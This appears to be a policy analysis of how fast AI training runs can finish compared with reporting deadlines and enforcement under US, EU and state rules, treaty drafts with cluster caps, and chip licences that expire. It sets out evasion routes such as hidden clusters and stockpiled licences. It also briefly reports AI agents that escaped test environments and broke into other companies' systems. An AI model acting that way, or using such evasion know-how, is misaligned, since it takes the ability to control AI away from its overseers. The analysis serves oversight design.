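The reporting threshold for clusters is the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, which would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A developer who wants to finish faster needs a bigger cluster, which must itself be reported. The hardware report therefore covers the fastest runs, which a report on training is most likely to miss. It gives the government the cluster's location but not the date of the run.

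The hardware threshold was fairly easy to stay under. The order counted only machines in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have stayed below the threshold, although together they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. A single site with 90,000 H100s would also have stayed below it, and could finish the same run in 32 days.

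The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify and report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model. Such reports would be useful because a cloud company has much less reason to hide a run than a customer who is breaking the rules.

Section 4.2 did not allow officials to halt a training run. Its reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony in support of national defence. The Commerce Department wanted the information mainly to learn whether the defence industry could count on having safe and reliable models.

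### Quarterly reports of six-month plans

In September 2024, Commerce proposed quarterly deadlines for the reports required by the order. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require companies to send a notice by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same dates applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The proposal no longer required a cluster to be in one data centre, and it raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

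Each notice covers the next six months, and a new one is due every three months, so any run planned at least three months in advance appears in a notice before it starts. This holds for both 10-day and 270-day runs, because it depends only on when the company plans the run. Companies usually plan large runs months ahead, since they have to secure the chips and electricity.

A quarterly report of completed runs would work much worse. It would arrive about 46 days after a run ended on average, and 92 days after in the worst case. Monthly or weekly reports would shorten the delay, but they would still arrive after the run had ended.

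The proposal had a gap for runs decided on just after a notice was due. Suppose a company with an idle cluster decides on 16 July to begin a run that it hadn't planned the day before. Its next notice is due on 15 October, 91 days later, and a 90-day run would have ended the previous day. The gap matters most for companies with a lot of spare computing capacity, which can start a run at short notice and finish it quickly.

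Even a notice filed on time would have given Commerce little information. The company had to identify the planned activity, but the proposal didn't require a start date, so officials might know only that a run would begin sometime in the next six months. Commerce would get details later by sending the company questions. The company had 30 days to answer, 14 more to complete an answer that Commerce found incomplete, and 7 to clarify anything still unclear, with the possibility of an extension. If Commerce sent each message on the first possible day, a company that used all its time would finish answering 51 days after the notice. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s that started on the day of the notice would have ended three weeks before then.

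President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule, so the best-designed deadline for short runs in either jurisdiction never took effect. In 2026 he issued his own order on advanced AI, number 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models for national security, without requiring a licence or advance clearance. At the end of 2026, no federal rule required American developers to announce a training run.

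### The European two-week notice

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. If a general-purpose model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore classes it as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

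The developer must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *Article 52* requires this notice without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model passes the threshold or after "it becomes known" that it will.

If only the first of these events counted, the notice would often not be due until after the run had ended. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation completes 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, and any cluster of more than about 21,000 can do so within the two weeks. Larger runs pass the threshold after a smaller share of their training, so the notice is more likely to be due before they end. A run of 10^26 FLOP at constant speed passes it a tenth of the way through, so the notice is due before the end if the whole run takes more than about 16 days. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP passes it halfway through, so the whole run would have to take more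 than 28 days.

The second event could come much earlier, depending on when a developer can be said to know. The European Commission takes a strict view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Because a recital of the Act (part of its explanatory preamble) states that training takes a lot of planning and that developers allocate the compute upfront, the Commission concludes that they should estimate their total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they have to keep track of their actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if the expected total rises above the threshold.

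The guidelines stop just short of requiring notice before training. A developer must estimate its compute before the run, but then has up to two weeks to notify the Commission. If it finishes the estimate on the morning training starts, it could wait until day 14, after a 10-day run has ended. The Commission could object that this was not "without delay", or that a company that had booked tens of thousands of chips must have known its total compute long before. Both objections seem reasonable, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

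The notice contains less information than an enforcer would want. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines offer two methods for making the estimate. One rearranges the duration formula to give total FLOP, so a developer that showed its working would reveal how long the run should take. The other multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of training tokens, which doesn't reveal the run's length. The notice doesn't have to include the start date or location. The estimate may also be off by 30%, which is equivalent to 27 days of a 90-day run at constant speed.

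### Adding up the stages of training

If each stage of training counted separately, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the threshold and do the rest as RL. The European guidelines close off most of this by counting all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, at whatever precision the chips work:

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | tests and evaluations of the model |
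| generating training data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away | generating training data that is public |
| earlier training of any weights the model starts from or merges | training a larger model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) |
| | training helper models, such as those that score answers during RL |
| | research experiments that only teach the staff something |

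If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. In RL, this includes the compute spent on attempts that the developer discards. Under the rule on starting weights, a developer that resumes a halted run from a checkpoint has to include the compute that went into that checkpoint.

Suppose pretraining takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and RL another 3 × 10^24. Neither stage reaches 10^25 alone, but the total does two thirds of the way through RL. A developer that planned both stages from the beginning should have given notice before pretraining, while one that added the RL later has two weeks from when it knew the total would reach 10^25.

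Distillation leaves a larger loophole. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house and use it to teach a smaller model whose total compute stays below 10^25 FLOP. That total would include the compute used to generate private training data with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model itself.

The European Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after pretraining starts as part of one model's life. This prevents a company from resetting the compute count by renaming the model, but it also seems to mean that each model needs only one notice. If a developer notified the Commission of a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and later put it through an RL run five times as large, the developer would have to keep assessing the risks, but Article 52 doesn't clearly require it to report the new run.

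The American proposal had the opposite weakness. It defined training broadly enough to include RL, so a large RL run would have needed its own notice. But it applied the threshold to a "training run" and didn't specify whether several stages counted as one run. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for RL could have argued that these were two runs, both below 10^26. That argument would have been harder to make under the original order, which referred to the computing power used to train a model.

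### What the Commission can do about a run

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, request measures to reduce the model's risks, have the model recalled from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before release.

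The Act's duties clearly apply during training. The Commission reads them as starting with the large pretraining run, and developers must assess and reduce risks from then on. It is less clear whether the enforcement powers also apply during training. The guidelines mention recall from the market but no order to stop training. The Commission could perhaps request a pause as a measure to reduce risk, but a developer would probably contest that, and a short run would be over before the dispute was resolved. A developer can also continue training on the same day it sends a notice, because the notice doesn't suspend the run.

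The Act's scope also depends on the EU market. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on that market, and its definition of such a model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines call for notice from companies that train a model intending to sell it in the EU. A company that trained a model purely to help its own researchers, and never offered it in the EU, could argue that it owed no notice, even though that model might be the most important one for a limit on training compute to cover.

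For companies that do want European customers, the threat of losing them could be a deterrent during training as well as after it. A developer that expects the Commission to keep a model off the market has less reason to finish it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, seems to share this view. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

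So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can then evaluate the model itself.

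On 6 November, the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and, in some cases, broken into other companies' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

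By Mätzler's date, 74 days passed between the first requests and the follow-up. A 90-day run that began with the first requests would have had 16 days left at the follow-up, and the Commission would still have been collecting information. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission had only just acquired its powers and nobody was asking it to stop a run. It would presumably move faster in an emergency. But Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first, which makes the procedure poorly suited to runs that last days or weeks.

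### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the federal order did, and settles the question of stages by adding fine-tuning, RL and other material changes to the original run. It applies to a developer as soon as it has begun to train such a model. Yet beginning a run doesn't oblige the developer to tell anyone. The main duties attach to later events:

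- **Release:** the developer publishes a report on the model before or when it deploys it.
- **Internal use:** developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- **Incidents:** the developer reports a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

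The duty on internal use fills part of the gap in the European rules because it covers models that a company never sells. But it applies only to a model that exists, or at least one good enough to use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. That is quick enough to be useful during a 10-day run, but only if something goes wrong in the run and the developer notices. A forbidden run without a safety incident doesn't trigger the reporting requirement. Both states can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but neither law sets up a way to halt training.

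### Federal bills in late 2026

By mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session before the midterm elections. Most of the proposals in the news dealt with finished models. Senators were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. If the bill replaced California's law without adding a federal duty to report, the government could have more power to act but less information to guide its use of that power.

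Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a system in which independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

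The 72 hours are a small part of the response time under such a system. They begin only when the evaluator has finished, and the time before that depends on how often evaluators visit and how long they take. The court's decision adds more time. An evaluation also needs a model, so for a run in progress it would have to rely on checkpoints.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would intervene before training. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it. The bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks and require companies to get government authorisation to develop certain other advanced models. A new federal department could order dangerous systems to be modified or disabled, and people who recklessly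 broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Authorisation solves the timing problem for developers who obey the law, because they can't start a run until the government has answered, whether the run would take 10 days or 270. If a developer starts without authorisation, the run is illegal from the first update, but inspectors still have to find it in time.

### The deadlines compared

The table below gives the latest lawful date for each report. The first three rows describe the Commerce proposal, which never took effect. The row on passing 10^25 FLOP assumes a run of 10^26 FLOP at constant speed, and the last two rows assume that the developer discovers an incident on the first day.

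An authority that needs 30 days to decide and act should subtract those 30 days from the days left in the run when a report arrives. It therefore could not stop a 10-day run using any of the reports that arrive after the start. It could do so using a report of plans, if the report came at least 20 days before the first update and the authority had the power to act on it.

| Report | 10-day run | 90-day run | 270-day run |
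|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: run already planned at the last quarterly date | before the start | before the start | before the start |
| Commerce: run decided on and started the day after a quarterly date | 81 days after the end | 1 day after the end | 179 days left |
| Commerce: final answers, if the run starts on the day of the notice | 41 days after the end | 39 days left | 219 days left |
| EU: estimate made more than two weeks before the start | before the start | before the start | before the start |
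| EU: estimate made on the first day | 4 days after the end | 76 days left | 256 days left |
| EU: two weeks after passing 10^25 FLOP | 5 days after the end | 67 days left | 229 days left |
| California: ordinary incident report, 15 days | 5 days after the end | 75 days left | 255 days left |
| New York: incident report, 72 hours | 7 days left | 87 days left | 267 days left |

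## Treaty drafts that limit cluster size or computing speed

Reporting rules leave a developer free to choose how fast it trains. A treaty could take that freedom away. If nobody may hold more than a few chips outside monitored sites, anyone who trains in secret has to train slowly, and even a slow authority should have time to find the run and halt it. A limit of this kind is a cluster cap. The duration formula gives the shortest run that is possible under it:

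shortest hidden run = banned total FLOP ÷ (largest unmonitored cluster × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Negotiators can choose the total training compute that is banned and the cap on cluster size or computing speed. Lowering the cap makes a hidden run longer. Raising the banned total does too, but only because it permits larger models.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need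 prior approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. Any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored site, a threshold that three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed.

The table shows how long 16 H100s at 50% utilisation need to reach each threshold.

| Total training | Rule above this amount | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
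|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban on further training of models older than the treaty | 145 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues sensibly use the 8-bit times, because a violator would pick the faster method. Two years is still more than twice as long as any run in Epoch AI's table.

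The lower threshold also solves a problem in Shavit's proposal, where inspectors could find a run too early to prove a violation. Under the MIRI draft, an unapproved run on 16 chips breaks the rules after a week, when it has used 1% of the compute at which the ban applies. Anyone who finds it in the 723 days before it reaches that limit can prove a violation without knowing how large a run its owner had planned.

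The delay is much shorter for someone who starts from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them have published the weights, which no treaty can recall. The draft therefore treats all further training of older models as "post-training" and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, an amount of computation that 16 chips can do in 73 days. A model post-trained with that much compute could be more capable than anything the same chips could train from scratch in two years.

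### Why 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes limiting what models can do as preferable to limiting compute, but nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, either. The paper argues that because of this uncertainty, the limit should be well below the largest existing runs. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the American reporting threshold and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A 10^24 FLOP run cost around a million dollars in 2025. The paper also predicts that one or two years would pass before a treaty took effect, during which better methods would make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

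The draft sets the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and because reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100s, which a hobbyist is unlikely to do by accident. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

A lower cap would be harder to enforce, and even this one may be too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that authorities probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

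This is a serious weakness, because the length of a secret run depends on the largest cluster that can stay hidden, whatever the legal cap. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. An authority that takes 30 days to respond can stop every such run only if it can detect any cluster of more than about 390 H100s. Chips for a larger hidden cluster may be available, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

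If the cap of 16 does hold, the same authority has 24 times as much time as it needs. Under the draft, that margin shrinks as methods improve.

### Bringing existing chips under control

A cap can't slow anyone down until the authorities have found the clusters that exceed it. Article V of the draft gives each country 120 days to locate all of them and move them into declared sites. An appendix sets a more gradual schedule, with two years for the smallest, so the authors would have to reconcile the two. Its deadlines are close to the time that a cluster of each size needs to reach the ban:

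| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Between 16 and 10,000 chips, the registration deadlines are short enough only for the smallest clusters in each size group. A cluster of 9,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 31 hours, but the authorities have ten days to register it. A cluster of 900 needs 13 days, and its deadline is day 100. Either could finish a forbidden run before its deadline.

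The proposal reduces this risk by starting early. Governments would start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before the treaty took effect, and on the first day staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of large sites, so most chips would come under control quickly, even though most clusters would take longer.

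Chips inside the monitored sites are still fast enough to finish a forbidden run within hours, so the draft relies on inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic to check them continuously. If these checks can't show what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch the chips off. The treaty's technical body could also slow training by limiting the speed of the chips or the links between them. Training needs far more communication between chips than ordinary use of a finished model, so limiting the links can slow training without much effect on ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that governments could securely introduce such limits with a year's preparation.

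The draft has no clause on runs already under way when it takes effect, and its definitions allow two readings. If a half-trained model counts as one created before the treaty, its developer may add at most 10^23 FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100s about 17 minutes. If it doesn't count, the whole run is subject to the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which any frontier run would have passed long ago. Either way, the developer has to stop almost immediately. The draft also leaves unclear who would keep the checkpoints. Because it lets people keep using models made before the treaty, developers would have a reason to train as much as they could during negotiations.

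Negotiations could take a long time. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible route that begins with joint declarations and research on verification. At the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs in advance. The ban comes only at the fourth stage, so advance notice, the kind of report best suited to short runs, could be in place well before it.

### What happens after a discovery

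A government that discovers a forbidden run in its own territory must report and halt it. The run may resume only if the technical body approves.

If one country suspects another, the procedure takes longer. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. An unsatisfied accuser can then ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the accused has 24 hours to let inspectors in, during which officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. These steps can take six days, plus the time the council needs to decide, which has no deadline.

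Six days are less than 1% of a training run that takes two years on 16 chips, but about half of the same run on 1,000 chips. On 10,000 chips, the run could be over before the accused government had to acknowledge the question. The drafters took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, and they say that five days may still be too long.

The council is a bigger problem than the deadlines. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it can order a challenge inspection only if both agree, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort to detect violations and receive everything the technical body learns. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Individual states may also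 disrupt the project by force as a last resort, without the council's approval.

A cluster cap does not protect against a government that openly expels inspectors from its large data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in 117 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to react, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They chose to keep the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

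### Limits on speed

Some proposals limit computing speed directly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that AI could replace people wholesale once it combines high capability, generality and autonomy. "How to not build AGI", a chapter of the revised version, proposes that no AI system be allowed to use more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce an output, including all the training behind it, or to run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s.

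The speed cap applies to models in use, not to training, so it doesn't set a minimum length for training runs. Aguirre wants it because a model that runs very fast can do far more thinking than people can follow. Training at the capped speed would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP, but a developer could use a faster cluster. One that sustained 10^21 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than 12 days.

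Extending the speed cap to training would set a real minimum run length, which would depend on the wording. If the cap covered the operations a run actually performs, the minimum would be 116 days. If it covered the chips' peak speed, a run at 40% utilisation would take 289 days, slightly longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI estimates as the longest sensible run.

Aguirre's plan limits hidden training through a rule in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. A cluster with fast internal links and a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission to keep running from a remote "governor" that receives data on its use. A violator that stays just below this speed would need 32 years to reach the plan's ban at 10^27 FLOP, even at full utilisation. With the same assumptions, 16 H100s would reach MIRI's ban in about two years. Aguirre's plan therefore forces a run 16 times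 as long, although it allows an unmonitored cluster about 60 times as large. This is because its training compute threshold is a thousand times as high, so a longer minimum run does not necessarily mean a stricter treaty.

The permission rule would take effect gradually. The American government would first ask companies not to begin any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, which seems to exempt runs already under way. Chipmakers would then have about a year to meet the hardware requirements, and developers would have the same period to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. An international agreement would follow.

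*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims more ambitiously to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. According to Aguirre, it would put all frontier development under a single international body. He supports it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. Any pair of fixed caps would weaken greatly over 20 years if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year. That compute would fall about 3.5 billionfold, and so would the time a violator needs.

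There may be room for that much progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could make computation about a trillion times more effective. It also puts the computation behind a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, the same amount at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. If that estimate is right, physics wouldn't rule out training a model with human abilities below the ban, though developers don't yet know how to do it.

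### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

At the usual rate of progress, the two-year delay shrinks quickly. A year after the treaty takes effect, 16 H100s would need eight months to train a model equivalent to one that originally took 10^24 FLOP. They would need 81 days after two years and 27 days after three, which is less than the 30-day response time. After a little over four years, training such a model would take less than 10^22 FLOP, so anybody could do it lawfully without telling the authorities.

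A single discovery could have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. An equally large advance would reduce two years to about 100 days without warning.

Better chips don't shorten the run in the same way, because the cap is on computing capacity and a faster chip counts as several H100s. But they make the permitted cluster cheaper, physically smaller and more energy-efficient. They do the same for an illegal cluster, which makes it harder to find.

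One response is to keep lowering the thresholds. The head of the MIRI draft's technical body could do this immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Aguirre would also let an international agency lower his cap. But a falling limit eventually covers consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

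The draft's main remedy is to restrict the research itself. The restrictions cover methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, better AI chips, and new ways to manufacture those chips. They don't cover research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors of approved runs would allow only techniques from an official list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the research ban. Officials would also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

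The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also point to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment someone produces it. Courts have not settled whether that law is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it.

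Even a partly successful research ban would make the 24-fold margin on 16 chips last much longer. The margin lasts just under three years at the usual progress of 3x a year, but it would last almost eight if the ban slowed progress to 1.5x a year.

Slower progress also makes the authority's job harder in one way, because a slowly trained model goes out of date less quickly. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the best run length would be 3.6 years if algorithms stopped improving. A ban on better chips would raise it further. A two-year run on a small cluster, which makes little sense today, could then be worthwhile.

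The case for watching a few thousand researchers has also weakened since Scher and colleagues made it. In 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much. By November 2026, METR was attributing much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that if finished models can do this research, a treaty has to control their use as well as their training, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

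Developers can also spread training over many sites, which weakens any cap on the size of a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines this possibility for very large lawful runs.

### Costs for lawful users

Most people affected by a 16-chip cap would have no interest in building a superintelligence. A university department with 24 H100s could still own them, but would probably have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Any later transfer would require 14 days' notice and approval.

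A company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would have to show the inspectors all its code and data. It could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved the run in writing. The run would take 14 hours on 1,000 H100s, so the approval could easily take longer than the training. The technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, including runs above the ban's threshold.

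More people would come under the cap as chips improved. If the price of computing power keeps falling at the rate Epoch AI assumes, 16 H100s' worth of capacity would cost about $110,000 after five years instead of $500,000. Aguirre acknowledges the same drawback in his own plan, since a fixed limit would eventually catch small clusters or even single chips. He also expects privacy objections, although he thinks monitoring could be limited to the amount of computing, with no access to models or data.

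*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but reply that without a treaty, a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

That reply supports having some limit, but it doesn't show that the limit must be as low as 16 chips. A cap of 390 chips would spare many universities and small companies, and an authority that could respond in 30 days would still have just enough time to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP. But that would leave no margin for better algorithms or for a cluster somewhat larger than the rules allow.

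## Chip licences that expire and chips that cannot train

A cluster cap gives a slow authority more time, but someone still has to find a forbidden run and switch off the chips. Engineers could instead build limits into the hardware. They could design chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing the chips' licences. Or manufacturers could stop making chips that can train models and replace them with chips that can only run models already trained.

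### How an expiring licence works

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work, counted in operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip can check a stored licence without contacting anyone.

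*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a version that needs only new firmware, building on earlier work by Kulp and others at the research institute RAND. It works as follows:

1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives it an allowance of clock cycles (the regular ticks that time a chip's work) and carries a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
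2. When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine, then searches its permanent memory for a licence that has a valid signature, names this chip and has a number it hasn't used before.
3. The chip counts its clock cycles as it runs.
4. When the allowance is gone, the chip looks for another licence and halts if it finds none.

A chip that counts clock cycles doesn't need to know the date. An owner who slows the clock to make a licence last longer also slows the chip. Chips probably have several clocks, though, and an owner might slow only the one that the firmware counts, so the paper suggests comparing them. A cycle allowance doesn't run down while the chip is off. An owner could therefore collect licences for idle chips and use them all on one run, unless the regulator limits how many unused licences a chip may hold.

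*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip divided into many blocks, each with a licence check and an off-switch built into its circuits. A block generates a random number and works only after the regulator signs that number, so an old licence can't be reused. In one example, each chip has 1,000 blocks, and each block needs two licences a day. A million such chips would need 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could set the rules for issuing them, but software would have to make nearly all the decisions.

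### How much training one licence allows

Suppose the regulator refuses all further licences from today, and every chip has just received one. The most training the owner can still do is

remaining compute = number of chips × effective speed per chip × licence period

For an H100 at 40% utilisation, the effective speed is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Licence period | 16,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
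|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 7 days | 3.9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 1 day | 5.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 12 hours | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |

A 30-day licence lasts long enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, so it would not prevent one. A 7-day licence would expire about a quarter of the way through that run, but an owner with 500,000 chips could finish it in time. To enforce the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, a licence for 100,000 chips would have to last less than seven hours.

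Training with 8-bit numbers doubles these amounts. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests storing several licences on each chip to avoid needless interruptions, but each spare allows another full licence period of training. With a 7-day licence and three spares, 100,000 chips could train for 28 days and almost reach 10^26 FLOP. Chips could also keep training after their licences expire if they only slow down instead of stopping. Slowing chips, the subject of *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), disrupts lawful users less than stopping them, but at a tenth of normal speed the same cluster would still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

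A chip with an expiring licence stops automatically if the regulator doesn't renew the licence. A regulator that renews every licence until someone objects can still act too late. If it takes 30 days to detect a violation and decide what to do, it will have renewed a weekly licence four times, and a 29-day run will have finished.

The result is different if the owner has to show before each renewal that it isn't doing a forbidden run, for example by accounting for the weight hashes in Shavit's scheme. Delay then hurts the owner, because the chips stop while the regulator is still deciding. This is the strongest argument for licences when runs are short, but it depends on a quick and reliable check of what the chips have been doing. Without one, an owner can get a licence for ordinary use and then use the chips for training.

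Expiring licences also limit chips that nobody can find. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 smuggled H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. If each chip had only one week-long licence, they would stop after seven days.

### Outages, tampering and the power of the issuer

Shorter licences leave less time to fix a fault. If the regulator's servers fail for a day, chips with 12-hour licences and no spares stop everywhere, including in hospitals and banks. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, an idle day would cost the owner of 100,000 chips about $2 million in wasted hardware if the chips last four years. One spare 12-hour licence would protect against most short failures, but it would double the compute a violator could use after a refusal, to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That seems a reasonable trade if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP is too low to allow it.

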